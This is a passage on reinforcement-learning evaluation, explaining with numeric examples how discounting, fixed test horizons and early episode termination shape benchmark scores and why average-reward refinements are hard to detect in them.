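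The usual score therefore favours average-reward methods. That is reasonable when γ is artificial, because discounting is then only a means to a high undiscounted return. But the score can't show that undiscounted return is the right goal. If the robot in a benchmark had a real 1% chance of breaking down at every step, the program with the lower score might be better.

Testing for a fixed number of steps also imposes a horizon. In the workshop example with a hundred-step installation, the old machine earns a total reward of 150 in a 150-step test and the new one earns 100. In a 1,000-step test, they earn 1,000 and 1,800. Someone who tuned γ on the shorter test would choose a value that keeps the old machine forever, and that choice would look correct on the same test.

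Results are harder to interpret when a task can end early. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the fast robot that falls every 100 steps scores 500 per run, and the careful one scores 4,500. Yet the fast robot earns more per step if the reset penalty is small. A fall forfeits all remaining rewards when the return is measured over a single run, but it is only a brief interruption under an average-reward method with a small reset penalty. When such a method scores badly, the cause may be this difference rather than a failure to learn.

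The finer undiscounted criteria barely affect these scores. If two policies both earn 5 per step and one has a single extra reward of 1, their returns after 1,000 steps are 5,001 and 5,000. An average over ten noisy episodes would rarely detect a difference of 0.02%. To test whether a program can learn to rank policies by average overtaking, researchers would need tasks like Denardo and Miller's, where the choices have the same average reward and differ only by a one-off gain.
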